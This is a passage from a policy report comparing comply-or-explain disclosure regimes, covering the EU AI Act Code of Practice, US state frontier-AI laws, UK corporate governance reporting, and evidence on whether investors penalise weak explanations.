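If Meta faced a comply-or-explain duty, Kaplan's general complaint would not be enough either. Meta would have to identify each measure in the Code that it did not follow. If it turned out to follow most of them, customers would learn far more than they do from the missing signature. But nobody could fine Meta for rejecting a measure if it gave reasons.

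xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. On evaluations, security and incidents, the AI Office will therefore check whether xAI does what the Code recommends. On transparency and copyright, xAI is in the same position as Meta and must show "alternative adequate means". The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties which that chapter covers.

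A list of signatories would include xAI but not Meta, even though both have the same burden of proof on copyright. It also would not show how many of the Code's copyright measures each company follows. xAI could reject the whole copyright chapter because of a single measure, without telling the public which one. Comply or explain would apply to each measure separately, so xAI would have to say which measures it accepted and which it rejected.

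### The American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead require each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework. A large developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and the EU has no revenue test, so a small company with a powerful model could have full duties in Europe and much lighter ones in California.

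SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework it requires must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. This resembles reporting against a code, except that the developer chooses which standards to discuss and does not have to address any of them measure by measure or explain each practice it leaves out.

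The law is much stronger than comply or explain once a developer has made a commitment. According to METR, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It must also publish a risk report for each new frontier model by the time the model is released, and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of AI. It can be penalised for failing to report an incident and for some false statements.

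Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both fall under SB 53. Alder's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Birch's framework promises only internal tests. If both keep their promises, both obey the law. If Alder then skips the outside tests to meet a deadline, it can be fined for breaking its promise, even though it ran the same tests as Birch.

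Alder's lawyers might respond by advising it to promise less next year. The White House Accord creates the same problem for its signatories. A comply-or-explain duty would help with Birch, which made no promise to break, because Birch would have to tell the public that it does not use outside experts and say why. But the duty would not replace the penalty on Alder for breaking its promise, since a company that skipped a test and disclosed it with a reason would have obeyed the rule.

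The limit of $1 million per violation may also be too low to change developers' behavior much. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is a greater threat to a big company.

The RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. It requires a more detailed framework, which should make vague promises harder. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. It still has no common code.

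From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must be competent in frontier safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. These conditions are stricter than anything in the White House Accord. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

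The auditor's report must also describe any material deviations from the law's framework requirements and give the reasons for them. This is the closest the three state laws come to the "explain" part of comply or explain. But the auditor compares the developer with the statute and the developer's own framework, so if Birch promised only internal tests and ran them, it has no deviation to explain. METR calls this a procedural audit because it checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe.

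Because the frameworks are public, a researcher could compare Alder's and Birch's with the EU Code and roughly identify the gaps in each. The researcher would still have to guess whether Birch had rejected outside testing, or used it and chosen not to promise it. A developer has good reason to leave useful practices out of its framework when breaking any promise could lead to a penalty.

### Approved codes in British workplace safety law

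British workplace safety law gives a code legal force in another way. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, approve codes of practice that give practical guidance on the legal duties of employers and others. One of these codes covers legionella, a bacterium that grows in water systems and causes a severe form of pneumonia.

Departing from an approved code is not in itself an offence. But if an employer is prosecuted for breaching the underlying duty, section 17 of the Act shifts the burden of proof. Once the prosecution proves that the employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must find against the employer on that point unless the employer shows that it met the duty in another way.

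Suppose a hotel controls legionella by a method that is not in the code, and a guest falls ill. If the hotel is prosecuted, it will have to persuade the court that its method met the legal standard. It will probably need test results and expert witnesses, and the prosecution can challenge both. A listed company's explanation rarely faces this kind of scrutiny.

However, the hotel did not have to report its departure in advance. It could have used an inferior method for ten years without telling anyone, as long as no inspector asked and no guest became ill. Comply or explain would have required it to disclose the departure every year, while there was still time to object.

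Like the hotel, a provider that has not signed the EU Code has to show that its alternative meets a binding duty. It also has to explain itself before anything has gone wrong, as a listed company does. The EU system does not go quite as far as section 17 on punishment, because the Act has no rule that treats a departure from the Code as proof of a breach. The Commission can fine a provider for a breach only if it finds that the provider broke the law intentionally or negligently.

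None of the AI laws matches the UK listing rule on the first three questions. The EU AI Act comes closest, but only companies that have not signed the Code have to explain an alternative to it, and they must prove that the alternative satisfies the Act.

| Regime | Must every company in the class report? | One common code? | May a company lawfully depart? | Who judges its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
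| UK listing rule | Yes, publicly | Yes | Yes, if it gives reasons | Shareholders |
| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly to the AI Office | Yes, but signing is optional | Yes, if it meets the Act's duties in another way | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, if it is a large developer | No, each developer writes its own framework | There is no common code to depart from, and breaking its own framework can lead to a penalty | Nobody judges why it left a practice out of its framework |
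| UK approved codes on workplace safety | No | Yes, for the subjects that have one | Yes, if it meets the legal duty in another way | A criminal court, if there is a prosecution |

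## What counts as an explanation, and how often companies give one

The UK listing rule requires a company to give reasons for a departure but sets no standard for them. The FRC has tried to supply one through guidance, and each year it reads the annual reports of 100 companies to see how they explain departures. It found only four good explanations in each of the two years for which it published a count. It also found that many companies claimed to follow the whole Code when they did not.

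### Five criteria

In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC lists five things that a good explanation should do:

- set the context, by naming the provision and describing the circumstances;
- give a convincing rationale for what the company does instead;
- consider the risks of the alternative and describe how the company is reducing them;
- state whether the company intends to comply, and when;
- be understandable and persuasive.

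A reader can easily check whether an explanation names the provision or gives a date, but two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it is persuasive. The FRC expects more detail for some departures than for others. A few sentences will do if a director resigns without notice, but a board that wants to keep its chair indefinitely should set out its reasons and the criteria it used.

The FRC has become less demanding about the list. In its 2021 guidance, it let companies judge how much to write on each criterion but said it expected them "to address all the criteria". In the 2026 version, the FRC omits that statement, calls the list a helpful checklist, and drops a warning that shareholders' support for a departure is not a sufficient explanation.

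The European Commission drew up a similar list in its non-binding Recommendation 2014/208/EU, addressed to member states in April 2014. Under the Recommendation, a company should name each part of the code it has departed from and explain how and why. If the departure is temporary, the company should state when it expects to comply. If it has adopted another measure, it should explain how that measure achieves the aim of the provision it replaces or contributes to good governance.

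The two lists differ on two points. The Commission wants companies to describe how they decided to depart from the code, which the FRC's five criteria leave out. This description can show whether the people who benefit from a departure also approved it. The FRC wants companies to discuss risks, which the Commission does not expressly mention.

### Two explanations of the same departure

Aldermoor, the invented manufacturer from earlier, kept its chair beyond the nine-year limit in Provision 19. Both explanations below are also invented. The first is boilerplate, meaning it could appear in any company's report.

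> The Board has considered the Chair's tenure and believes that her extensive experience and knowledge of the business continue to be of great value. The Board is satisfied that she remains effective and that her continued service is in the best interests of the company and its shareholders.

The second could only be about Aldermoor.

> Aldermoor did not comply with Provision 19 from 1 April to 31 December 2026 because the chair had been on the board for more than nine years. Our chief executive retired in June 2026 and his successor came from outside the company. The other directors met without the chair and considered replacing her at the same time as the chief executive. They decided against it because none of them had been on the board for more than three years. A chair who has served this long may become less willing to challenge management, so the senior independent director now reviews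 her performance every six months. We consulted our ten largest shareholders, three of whom would have preferred a one-year extension. The chair will leave at the annual meeting in May 2028, and we will begin looking for her successor in June 2027.

The scores in this table are illustrative, and the FRC does not score explanations itself. A company gets 0 for a criterion it ignores, 1 for a general or partial answer, and 2 for a specific one.

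| Criterion | Boilerplate | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 0: no provision, dates or circumstances | 2: gives all three |
| Rationale | 1: cites experience, which every long-serving chair has | 1: explains why the chair stayed, but not why one extra year was too short |
| Risks | 0: mentions none | 2: names a risk and a safeguard |
| Intention to comply | 0: gives no date | 2: gives a leaving date and a date for starting the search |
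| Understandable and persuasive | 1: easy to read, but offers no evidence | 2: gives facts that shareholders can check |
| Total out of 10 | 2 | 9 |

The boilerplate would probably still satisfy the listing rule if Aldermoor named the provision and the dates elsewhere in its report. In its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), the FRC objected to explanations of this kind. Every board member should have experience and knowledge, so these qualities do not explain why a particular chair has to stay.

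Some real companies do much better. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022) praised the insurer Admiral, whose chair reached nine years on the board in March 2021. A founder had just stepped down as chief executive, and the board wanted her to stay for continuity while his successor settled in. It said she would leave by March 2024. It also acknowledged that she might become less independent, and asked the senior independent director to monitor this.

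A high score does not prove that the company made the right decision. In its 2025 review, the FRC gave an example of a "more robust" explanation from a company that had departed from Provision 21, which recommends that an outsider help to review the board's performance at least every three years. The company's external review had been due in 2021. The company had put it off every year since because of changes on the board, had used internal reviews with a third-party survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and still had not decided what to do in 2025. The explanation is candid and detailed, but the external review was four years late and had no new date.

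A reader also cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is true. Aldermoor would keep its score of 9 even if the senior independent director never carried out the six-monthly reviews.

### What the FRC found

The FRC's reviews since 2020 provide the longest recent series on both departures and explanations. Each covers 100 companies that follow the Code. The figures for 2020 to 2023 come from the *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023), and later figures come from the FRC's subsequent reviews.

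| Year of review | Companies declaring at least one departure | The FRC's view of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | Four of high quality, among 74 departures |
| 2021 | 64 | No significant improvement |
| 2022 | 73 | Four of good quality |
| 2023 | 63 | A slight improvement |
| 2024 | 28 | Often vague |
| 2025 | 25 | Some transparent, others narrow and unclear |
| 2026 | 39 | Inconsistent |

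The 2026 review was the first to test companies against the 2024 edition of the Code. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and reviews of the board's performance. Almost every company that declared a departure said which provision it had departed from, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Smaller companies departed slightly more often than larger ones.

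The rise from 25 to 39 may be less significant than it looks, because the FRC draws a new random sample each year rather than following the same companies. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 between two samples of this size. The fall from 63 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 is much too large to be due to chance. The FRC attributes it mainly to more companies following a provision on executive pensions as old contracts ended.

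Macfarlanes reports that the FRC considers the 39% of companies declaring a departure broadly consistent with a longer-term pattern of about one third. That pattern does not match the FRC's own figures for 2021 to 2023, when about two thirds of companies declared a departure. The average for all seven years is 48%.

It is harder to tell whether explanations have improved, because the FRC's reviews from 2023 to 2025 describe their quality without counting the good ones. In a press release about the 2025 review, the FRC (2025) said companies were "increasingly" giving clear and specific explanations. A year later, it said quality "continues to require improvement". Even if explanations were better in 2025, companies may not have put more effort into them. Only 25 companies departed from the Code that year, compared with 73 in 2022, and those with the weakest reasons may have started to comply.

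### Missing and empty explanations

A company can fail its readers in three ways: by admitting a departure without giving a reason, by giving a reason that contains no information, or by falsely claiming full compliance. These failures need different remedies, but a single figure for "poor explanations" would not distinguish them.

Missing explanations are the easiest to detect, since a reader only has to check whether the company gave a reason. They also seem to be the least common. In 2020 the FRC found one missing explanation among the 74 departures. It has reported others since, including cases where companies explained one departure but not the rest.

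Some companies give a date instead of a reason. A company might write that its audit committee will have enough members by June, without saying why it has too few. The listing rule requires a reason even if the company has already fixed the problem. A date is still useful, because shareholders can check next year whether the company met it.

Empty explanations are much more common. In the 2020 sample, 16 companies departed from Provision 9, which recommends that the chair be independent when appointed and not also serve as chief executive. The FRC found no satisfactory explanation from any of them. One company wrote only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". The FRC reprinted this sentence in its 2026 guidance, but it comes from the earlier round of reports and is not evidence of current practice.

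In 2022 the FRC found that some foreign companies listed in London had departed from a provision because their home country's law did not require the practice, or because it was not common there. These reasons are also weak, because they explain why the practice was unfamiliar to the company but not why shareholders are better off without it. AI developers could easily use the same excuse, since they operate in many countries with different laws.

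Companies may also repeat the same text every year. According to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2020), the FCA reviewed annual reports for periods ending in 2016, 2017 and 2018 and found that some disclosures were boilerplate and had hardly changed. Repetition can be justified if the company's reason is still valid. But if a board writes in three successive reports that it is "keeping the matter under review", shareholders can reasonably ask what the reviews concluded.

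A specific explanation can be short. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) includes a model explanation, two short paragraphs long, for a company whose chief executive receives a pension contribution worth 25% of salary, while other employees receive 10%. The company had signed the contract before the Code recommended equal rates. It has now agreed with the chief executive to cut the contribution by five percentage points a year, and gives the date on which the rates will match.

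### False claims of full compliance

In 2020, 58 of the 100 companies claimed full compliance with the Code. The FRC later reported that most of the 58, so at least 30, had failed to disclose at least one departure. At most 28 companies therefore followed every provision, and the claimed rate of full compliance was at least twice the true rate.

Some of the undisclosed departures were serious. The FRC found one company whose chair had been on the board for more than 20 years, yet the company did not acknowledge departing from the nine-year limit. Other departures were closer to clerical errors. Provision 41, for instance, lists seven matters that a company should cover when describing its pay committee's work. A company that covered five and claimed full compliance made a false statement, but probably did little harm to its shareholders.

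The provision on executive pensions shows how misleading these claims can be. Provision 38 of the 2018 Code recommended that directors receive pension contributions at the same rate as the rest of the workforce. In 2020 only 11 companies declared that they did not comply. According to the FRC's 2021 review, those 11 were 16% of the companies that had not aligned their pensions, which implies a total of about 69. The table repeats this calculation for 2021. For 2023 it uses the FRC's direct counts of 36 companies that declared a departure and 11 that departed without declaring it.

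| Year of review | Companies that declared a pension departure | Companies with unaligned pensions | Share that declared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | About 69 | 16% |
| 2021 | 27 | About 63 | 43% |
| 2023 | 36 | 47 | 77% |

The number of declared departures more than tripled over these three years, while the number of companies with unaligned pensions fell by about a third. Practice was improving and companies were becoming more honest about it, but anyone who looked only at the declarations would have concluded that practice was getting worse.

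Many of the false claims may have been honest mistakes. Of the 11 companies that did not declare their pension departure in 2023, seven explained that they had aligned the contributions of one executive director. All 11 gave a date by which they would align the rest. They had published the relevant facts but failed to recognise them as a departure, perhaps because they thought a firm plan to comply was as good as compliance. The FRC doesn't estimate how many companies intended to mislead.

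Other companies use wording that makes a false claim hard to identify. They commonly say that they complied with every provision "except as specifically identified in this report". A reader has to search the whole annual report, which may run to hundreds of pages, to find any exceptions. In a separate review, the FCA criticised companies that claimed to follow a code "as far as is relevant" without giving details. It said these statements did not appear to meet its rules.

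Pressure from the FRC seems to have reduced the number of false claims. It published its guidance in February 2021, after the poor results of the 2020 review, and declared departures then rose from 42 to 64 and later to 73. In 2024 the FRC found only a small number of undisclosed departures, far fewer than a year earlier. Companies apparently found it easier to admit departures than to justify them, and explanations did not improve as quickly. The FRC found only four good ones in 2022, the same number as in 2020.

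The FRC could catch these companies because the evidence was often in the same document as the claim. Annual reports contain directors' appointment dates and pension contributions, so a reviewer can compare them with the statement on the Code. An AI developer's claim that outside experts had tested its model before release would be much harder to check, unless the developer also had to publish who the testers were and when they had access.

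### Why other surveys give different figures

The accounting firm Grant Thornton has run its own survey for more than 20 years. It covers the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market, whereas the FRC's sample also includes smaller companies. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review* (2022) analysed 273 annual reports and found that 35% of companies said they complied fully with the Code, compared with 27% in the FRC's sample for the same year.

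Larger companies appear to comply more often. In the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies, 39% complied fully in 2022 and 49% in 2023, according to figures from the legal publisher Practical Law cited in a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk. Each figure is 12 percentage points above the FRC's for the same year. A large company can probably fill a vacancy on its audit committee more quickly, and it has more staff to deal with the Code. It may also attract more criticism when it departs from a provision.

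Grant Thornton and the FRC disagree much more about the quality of explanations, and the size of companies cannot explain that difference. Grant Thornton found that 75% of the companies that did not comply in 2022 gave detailed explanations, up from 63% in 2019. The FRC found four good explanations in a sample where 73 companies had departed from the Code, so no more than about 5% of the departures had one. The two organisations were measuring different things. A company can explain in detail how its pay committee works without mentioning the risks or saying when it will comply, and the FRC would not count that as a good explanation.

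Both figures are correct, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Anyone who cites a percentage of "adequate" explanations therefore has to say what a company had to write for its explanation to count. For an AI code, the regulator could settle the standard by publishing its test and several scored examples before the first reports arrive.

### Earlier studies in Britain and Europe

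Academics found similar weaknesses long before the FRC's current reviews. In *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud followed 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, which on its own would have suggested that the system was working well, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations.

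The problem extended beyond Britain. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, examined companies in 18 member states and found that explanations were insufficient in more than 60% of the cases where a company had departed from its national code. National codes recommend different things, so the result is better evidence that the problem was widespread than a basis for ranking countries.

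*Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), by David Seidl, Paul Sanderson and John Roberts, analyses British and German companies' statements about recommendations they did not follow. In some statements, the company gave no real justification. In others, it cited its particular circumstances, such as its size, and in others it argued that the recommendation itself was a bad one.

The FRC's criteria suit companies that cite their circumstances, because they include background, an alternative and often a date for compliance. They are less suitable for a company that rejects a provision in principle and never intends to follow it. Yet such an objection may be very useful to the people who write the code. If several AI developers argued that a recommended test did not measure the intended danger, the code's writers would need to know, even if none of the developers offered a timetable.

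### Why a high compliance rate proves little

A company can comply with a code without changing its practices. Most large companies already had audit committees when the Cadbury Committee recommended them, so they could declare compliance immediately. An AI safety code that recommended only what the leading developers already do would also have a high compliance rate from the start.

The rate also depends on how demanding the code is. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* found that 59% of companies claimed full compliance with the new 2018 Code, compared with 73% under the old one the year before. The rate fell because the new Code required more, not because British companies had become worse run. A code's drafters could restore the higher rate by removing the difficult provisions.

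Companies may also follow the wording of a provision while missing its purpose. In its review of reports published in 2019, the FRC found that most companies claimed full or nearly full compliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC annual review of the UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020) reports that the FRC thought many had simply concentrated on meeting each provision, which gave readers little insight into how the companies were run. Some may have adopted unsuitable arrangements to avoid explaining a departure to investors.

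The FRC has welcomed both a rise and a fall in declared departures. When they peaked in 2022, it said the increase showed the benefits of a flexible code. When they fell sharply in 2024, it attributed the change to better compliance on pensions. Both interpretations are plausible, but if a rise and a fall can both count as good news, the figure is a weak test of how well the code is working.

Only 28 companies declared a departure from the Code in 2024, but the true number may have been higher. In the same review, the FRC found 25 companies that did not report clearly, or at all, on whether they had reviewed the effectiveness of their internal controls, which the 2018 Code already recommended. These came from a larger group of 130 reports, and the FRC does not say how many of the 25 had claimed full compliance, though some probably had.

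The best evidence that the Code changed what companies do comes from the pension provision, because a reviewer could check the practice in each company's accounts rather than rely on the company's claim to have complied. About 69 of the 100 companies in the 2020 sample had unaligned pensions, compared with 47 in 2023. By 2025 only three companies explained a departure from the provision, though the true number may be a little higher because this figure counts only what companies declared. The Code was not the only influence, since some shareholders had voted against companies' pay policies over the same issue.

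## Whether investors penalise poor explanations

The UK listing rule leaves shareholders to judge a company's reasons for departing from the Code. If investors don't penalise weak reasons, the board has little incentive to write better ones. Comply or explain therefore depends on market discipline, meaning pressure from investors, lenders, customers or insurers that discourages a practice without a legal penalty. British investors seem to have pressed companies to comply more than to explain themselves well. A Canadian rule on women directors worked better, perhaps because investors could easily see which boards had none.

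### How market discipline is supposed to work

Investors can penalise a poor explanation only if they:

1. read it;
2. can tell a good reason from a bad one;
3. care about the difference;
4. have a way to act, by complaining, voting or selling.

A board that expects investors to penalise a poor explanation is likely to improve it before anyone complains. Investors may therefore influence companies even in years when they never vote against a director, which makes market discipline hard to measure.

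Reading explanations takes time, and an investor who does it keeps little of the benefit. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a company worth £500 million. It challenges a poor explanation, and the resulting change raises the company's value by 0.1%, or £500,000. The fund gains £5,000, and the other shareholders, who did none of the work, gain £495,000. If the fund's manager charges 0.1% of assets a year, the manager earns an extra £5 a year.

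Many of the investors with the strongest reasons to read companies' explanations have left the British market. According to the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, UK insurers and pension funds owned 52% of UK listed companies in 1990 and just over 4% in 2020. Large index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index, invest in thousands of companies and have few staff to engage with each one.

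Investors who dislike an explanation may also find it hard to sell their shares. An index fund generally has to keep a company's shares while the company stays in the index. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, notes that other large investors may have policies or contracts that prevent a sale, or may lose money by selling a big block of shares. Small investors can sell more easily, but may decide their stake is too small to justify watching the company.

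### Evidence from British share prices

In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno compared explanations with share returns for the 245 companies that their 2010 article also covers. They called an explanation specific if it contained checkable facts about the company. In 1998, for example, BBA said it had not appointed a senior independent director because three non-executives had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. The researchers classed Reuters' 1999 explanation, that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", as general.

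For most provisions, about two in ten departures had a specific explanation, six had a general one and two had none. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues formed one portfolio of shares in companies that had complied fully or given specific reasons for departing, and another of shares in companies that had departed with general reasons or none. The first returned 5% a year more than the second. When Arcot and Bruno compared companies of similar size and similar ratios of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12% a year.

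Compliance alone predicted returns much less well than companies' explanations did. Companies that complied did not do significantly better than those that departed from the code, and companies that gave specific reasons for departing did about as well as those that complied.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that investors weren't paying attention to explanations, rather than as a penalty for poor ones. Suppose a badly run company's shares trade at £100 but are worth only £90. If investors recognise the problem from a vague explanation, they sell immediately, the price falls to £90, and later buyers can expect a normal return. If investors ignore the explanation, the price stays at £100 and the shares do badly over the following years as the problems emerge. A lasting gap of 12% a year would have offered an easy profit to anyone who bought the first portfolio and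 sold the second, so few investors can have been making this trade.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, and Faure-Grimaud and colleagues thought momentum probably differed between the groups. The period also included the end of the technology boom, which may have affected the groups differently. Even an accurate figure would show only that poor explanations and poor returns occurred together. A careless board may both explain and manage badly, in which case making it write better explanations would not improve the company.

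The way companies changed their explanations also suggests that investors paid little attention to them. Most companies kept the same type of explanation until they fully complied, without first moving from general reasons to specific ones. Most companies that stopped complying with a provision gave no reason. Large shareholders may have heard better reasons in private, but a company with a good reason could easily have published it, and telling only some shareholders carries legal risks.

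### Investors' patience in good years

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, examined whether a company's share price affects which governance arrangements investors will accept, while most research on this subject examines whether governance affects the share price. They studied "serial non-compliers" in the FTSE 100, companies with an established record of departing from the Code, and found a prima facie link between share price performance and investors' tolerance of departures. Investors seemed to rely on the share price because it was easier than judging whether a company's alternative was as good as the provision it replaced.

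MacNeil and Li's finding is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Successful companies may have had better reasons for departing from the Code. The FTSE 100 also includes only companies with high market values, so a persistent non-complier whose shares collapsed would probably have left the index. The non-compliers that remained would look successful whatever investors thought of their governance.

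The supermarket chain Morrison failed to comply with six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues examined. In 2004 it disclosed that it had no non-executive directors and no audit committee, and said its directors "regularly review the situation". Shareholders apparently did not object while the company was doing well, but their patience then ended quickly.

In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more soon followed, and over the next year its shares did nearly 40% worse than the FTSE 100. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. Shareholders were able to change the board, but did so only after they had lost money, and they demanded compliance rather than a better explanation. A safety code would need investors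 to object earlier, before an accident harmed other people.

### Firm value in Canada

Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime*, found stronger support for the theory in Canada. They scored companies on 47 recommended practices, giving 1 point for adopting a practice, 2 for explaining an alternative that served the same purpose, and 0 for doing neither. Most earlier studies had treated every departure as a failure to comply.

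The three invented companies below show the difference between the methods.

| Company | Practices adopted | Alternatives explained | Unexplained gaps | Luo and Salterio's score | Score counting only adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| B | 40 | 7 | 0 | 54 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 7 | 40 | 40 |

Fewer than 7% of the real companies adopted all 47 practices, while about 45% adopted between 42 and 46. Companies with higher scores tended to have a much higher Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. They also had a slightly higher return on equity, the profit a company earns on its shareholders' investment. Both relationships weakened or disappeared when Luo and Salterio used the more conventional measures. This suggests that the explanations contained useful information that a count of adopted practices does not capture.

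It does not follow that good explanations made the companies more valuable. A capable board may choose sensible alternatives, describe them well and also run a profitable business. A valuable company can also afford more advice on its annual report. Yang notes in *Does Adopting High-Standard Corporate Governance Increase Firm Value* that many studies find no significant connection between governance and firm value, and that results vary by country and method.

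Luo and Salterio's scoring also assumes that a well-explained alternative is better than compliance. A company that replaced all 47 practices with well-explained alternatives would score 94, twice as much as one that adopted them all. This may be reasonable for a company that has adapted a few practices to its circumstances, but would be strange for a developer that had replaced every recommended safety test with its own.

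If Canadian companies with good explanations were worth more, investors may already have noticed that they were better run, whereas the gap in British returns suggests that investors there had not. Neither study observed investors reading an explanation and deciding what to do.

### A rule that investors did respond to

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from a Canadian rule that took effect at the end of 2014. It required listed companies to disclose whether they had a policy on women directors, whether they considered the representation of women when choosing directors, and whether they had set a target. A company could answer no to any of these questions if it explained why.

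*The Impact of a Principles-Based Approach to Director Gender Diversity* (Bakke, Field and colleagues, 2026) compares the change in the share of women directors on Canadian boards with the change at similar companies listed in the United States, which faced no such regulation. Before the rule, the share had followed parallel trends in the two groups, and women held about 10% of Canadian board seats. In the two years after the rule, the share rose by about four percentage points more in Canada than in the comparison group. The comparison removes trends that affected both countries equally.

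Investors seem to have caused part of the increase. When an all-male board dismissed targets as unnecessary or inappropriate, the chair of its nominating committee, which proposes new directors, received more votes against or withheld. Institutional investors also raised the subject with companies more often after the rule, and more women directors and more targets followed.

But this was an unusually easy subject for investors to judge. They could count the women on a board without understanding the company's business, and many already had a view on the issue. They would find it much harder to decide whether an alternative audit arrangement was as good as the recommended one. Bakke and colleagues expect their results to apply best where institutional investors are active, many shareholders vote and companies' disclosures are easy to compare.

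The share price results are less useful as evidence of a penalty, because shares in companies with all-male boards rose. They gained 2% over two days when the regulator announced in July 2013 that it planned a comply-or-explain rule. Investors had already expected some kind of regulation, and Bakke and colleagues think they were probably relieved that it would not be a quota.

### Suspicion of every departure

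Investors can also be too quick to penalise a departure. If they treat good and bad explanations alike, a company gains nothing by explaining itself well and will often find it safer to comply, or claim to. In guidance published on 16 March 2026, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to view departures with suspicion. Companies therefore claimed full compliance even when another arrangement would have served their shareholders better, and filled their reports with boilerplate.

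The FRC gives no figure for how common this is, but the complaint is much older than its guidance. In a November 2005 letter to the *Financial Times*, the chairman of the publisher Informa said some shareholder organisations ignored explanations and others criticised companies for failing to tick every box. *The Limits of Flexible Regulation* (Sanderson, Seidl and Roberts, 2013) found that large companies tended to feel considerable pressure to be seen to comply fully. Reddy's *Thinking Outside the Box* counts a company's failure to use the Code's flexibility as a form of box-ticking.

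Investors can pressure companies to comply even if they don't read the explanations. They can see at a glance that a company has departed from a provision, but judging its reasons takes time. They may overlook the departure when profits are high and hold it against the board when profits fall, without considering the explanation in either case.

Investors have some reason to be suspicious of explanations. Good ones were rare in the FRC's reviews, so an investor with no time to read an explanation would usually have been right to assume it was poor. Companies with good reasons for not complying then suffer for other companies' poor explanations, and may stop writing good ones.

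Many institutional investors rely on proxy advisers, firms that study the resolutions at company meetings and recommend how to vote. One of the largest is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Because advisers cover many meetings, they apply standard policies. Under a hypothetical policy of recommending votes against any chair who has served more than nine years, Aldermoor's chair would get the same recommendation whether the company published the boilerplate or the specific explanation from the previous section.

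The adviser could allow an exception when a company gives a leaving date and describes its safeguards. But its staff would then have to read every explanation, and companies would soon learn which phrases earned the exception. A standard policy is also cheap and predictable for investors, and makes it harder for a persuasive board to get special treatment. Clients can ignore the adviser's recommendation, but those who hire an adviser to avoid reading annual reports are unlikely to check the reports themselves.

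The FRC has asked investors and proxy advisers to build flexibility into their voting policies and to view departures favourably when the explanation is transparent and informative. It has also revised its Stewardship Code, a voluntary code for investors and the firms that serve them. According to Professional Pensions' *FRC overhauls the Investor Stewardship Code*, the new version is the first with specific principles for proxy advisers. The FRC is treating 2026 as a transition year and will not remove existing signatories after their applications that year, so it is too early to know whether the new principles will affect how advisers judge explanations.

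Some in the investment community also worry about too much flexibility. ISS's *Are market challenges eroding the UK's long-standing good governance practices* discusses several recent relaxations, including an FRC clarification that companies may pay non-executive directors partly in shares. It reports that some commentators see these changes together as a "piecemeal erosion" of shareholder protections. Investors who agree would have reason to insist on strict compliance, even if an individual departure seemed harmless.

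In *Thirty Years and Done*, Cheffins and Reddy (2022) argue for abolishing both the Code and comply or explain. They say much of the Code's content is now irrelevant and that expectations of disclosure and compliance have risen. If companies no longer feel free to depart from the Code, it imposes many of the burdens of a binding rule without Parliament's approval. Abolition would remove those burdens, but also the duty to disclose departures, which still gives useful information to investors willing to read the disclosures.

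### Controlling shareholders

Where one shareholder can outvote all the others, the company has little reason to write explanations that would persuade the rest. Concentrated ownership is common in Italy. *The myth of the "good governance code"* (Lepore, Pisano and colleagues, 2018) examined the governance statements of 75 non-financial companies listed there in 2016. It scored how well each company disclosed its compliance with recommendations on the board and explained its departures. Most companies complied with most of the recommendations, but those that departed did not explain why adequately. Disclosure was worse where ownership was more concentrated, and better where the large shareholders held more equal stakes and could check one another.

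The type of owner also mattered. Lepore and colleagues found poorer disclosure where ownership was highly concentrated and the dominant shareholder was a financial institution. Alvino, Lepore and colleagues (2019), in *The moderating role of family ownership on the relationship between ownership*, found that the link between concentrated ownership and disclosure was stronger in companies with a dominant family shareholder. Investors in Italy may also be unable to trust companies' claims of compliance, as *Comply or explain? Investor protection through Corporate Governance Codes* found that Italian listed companies complied much less than they declared.

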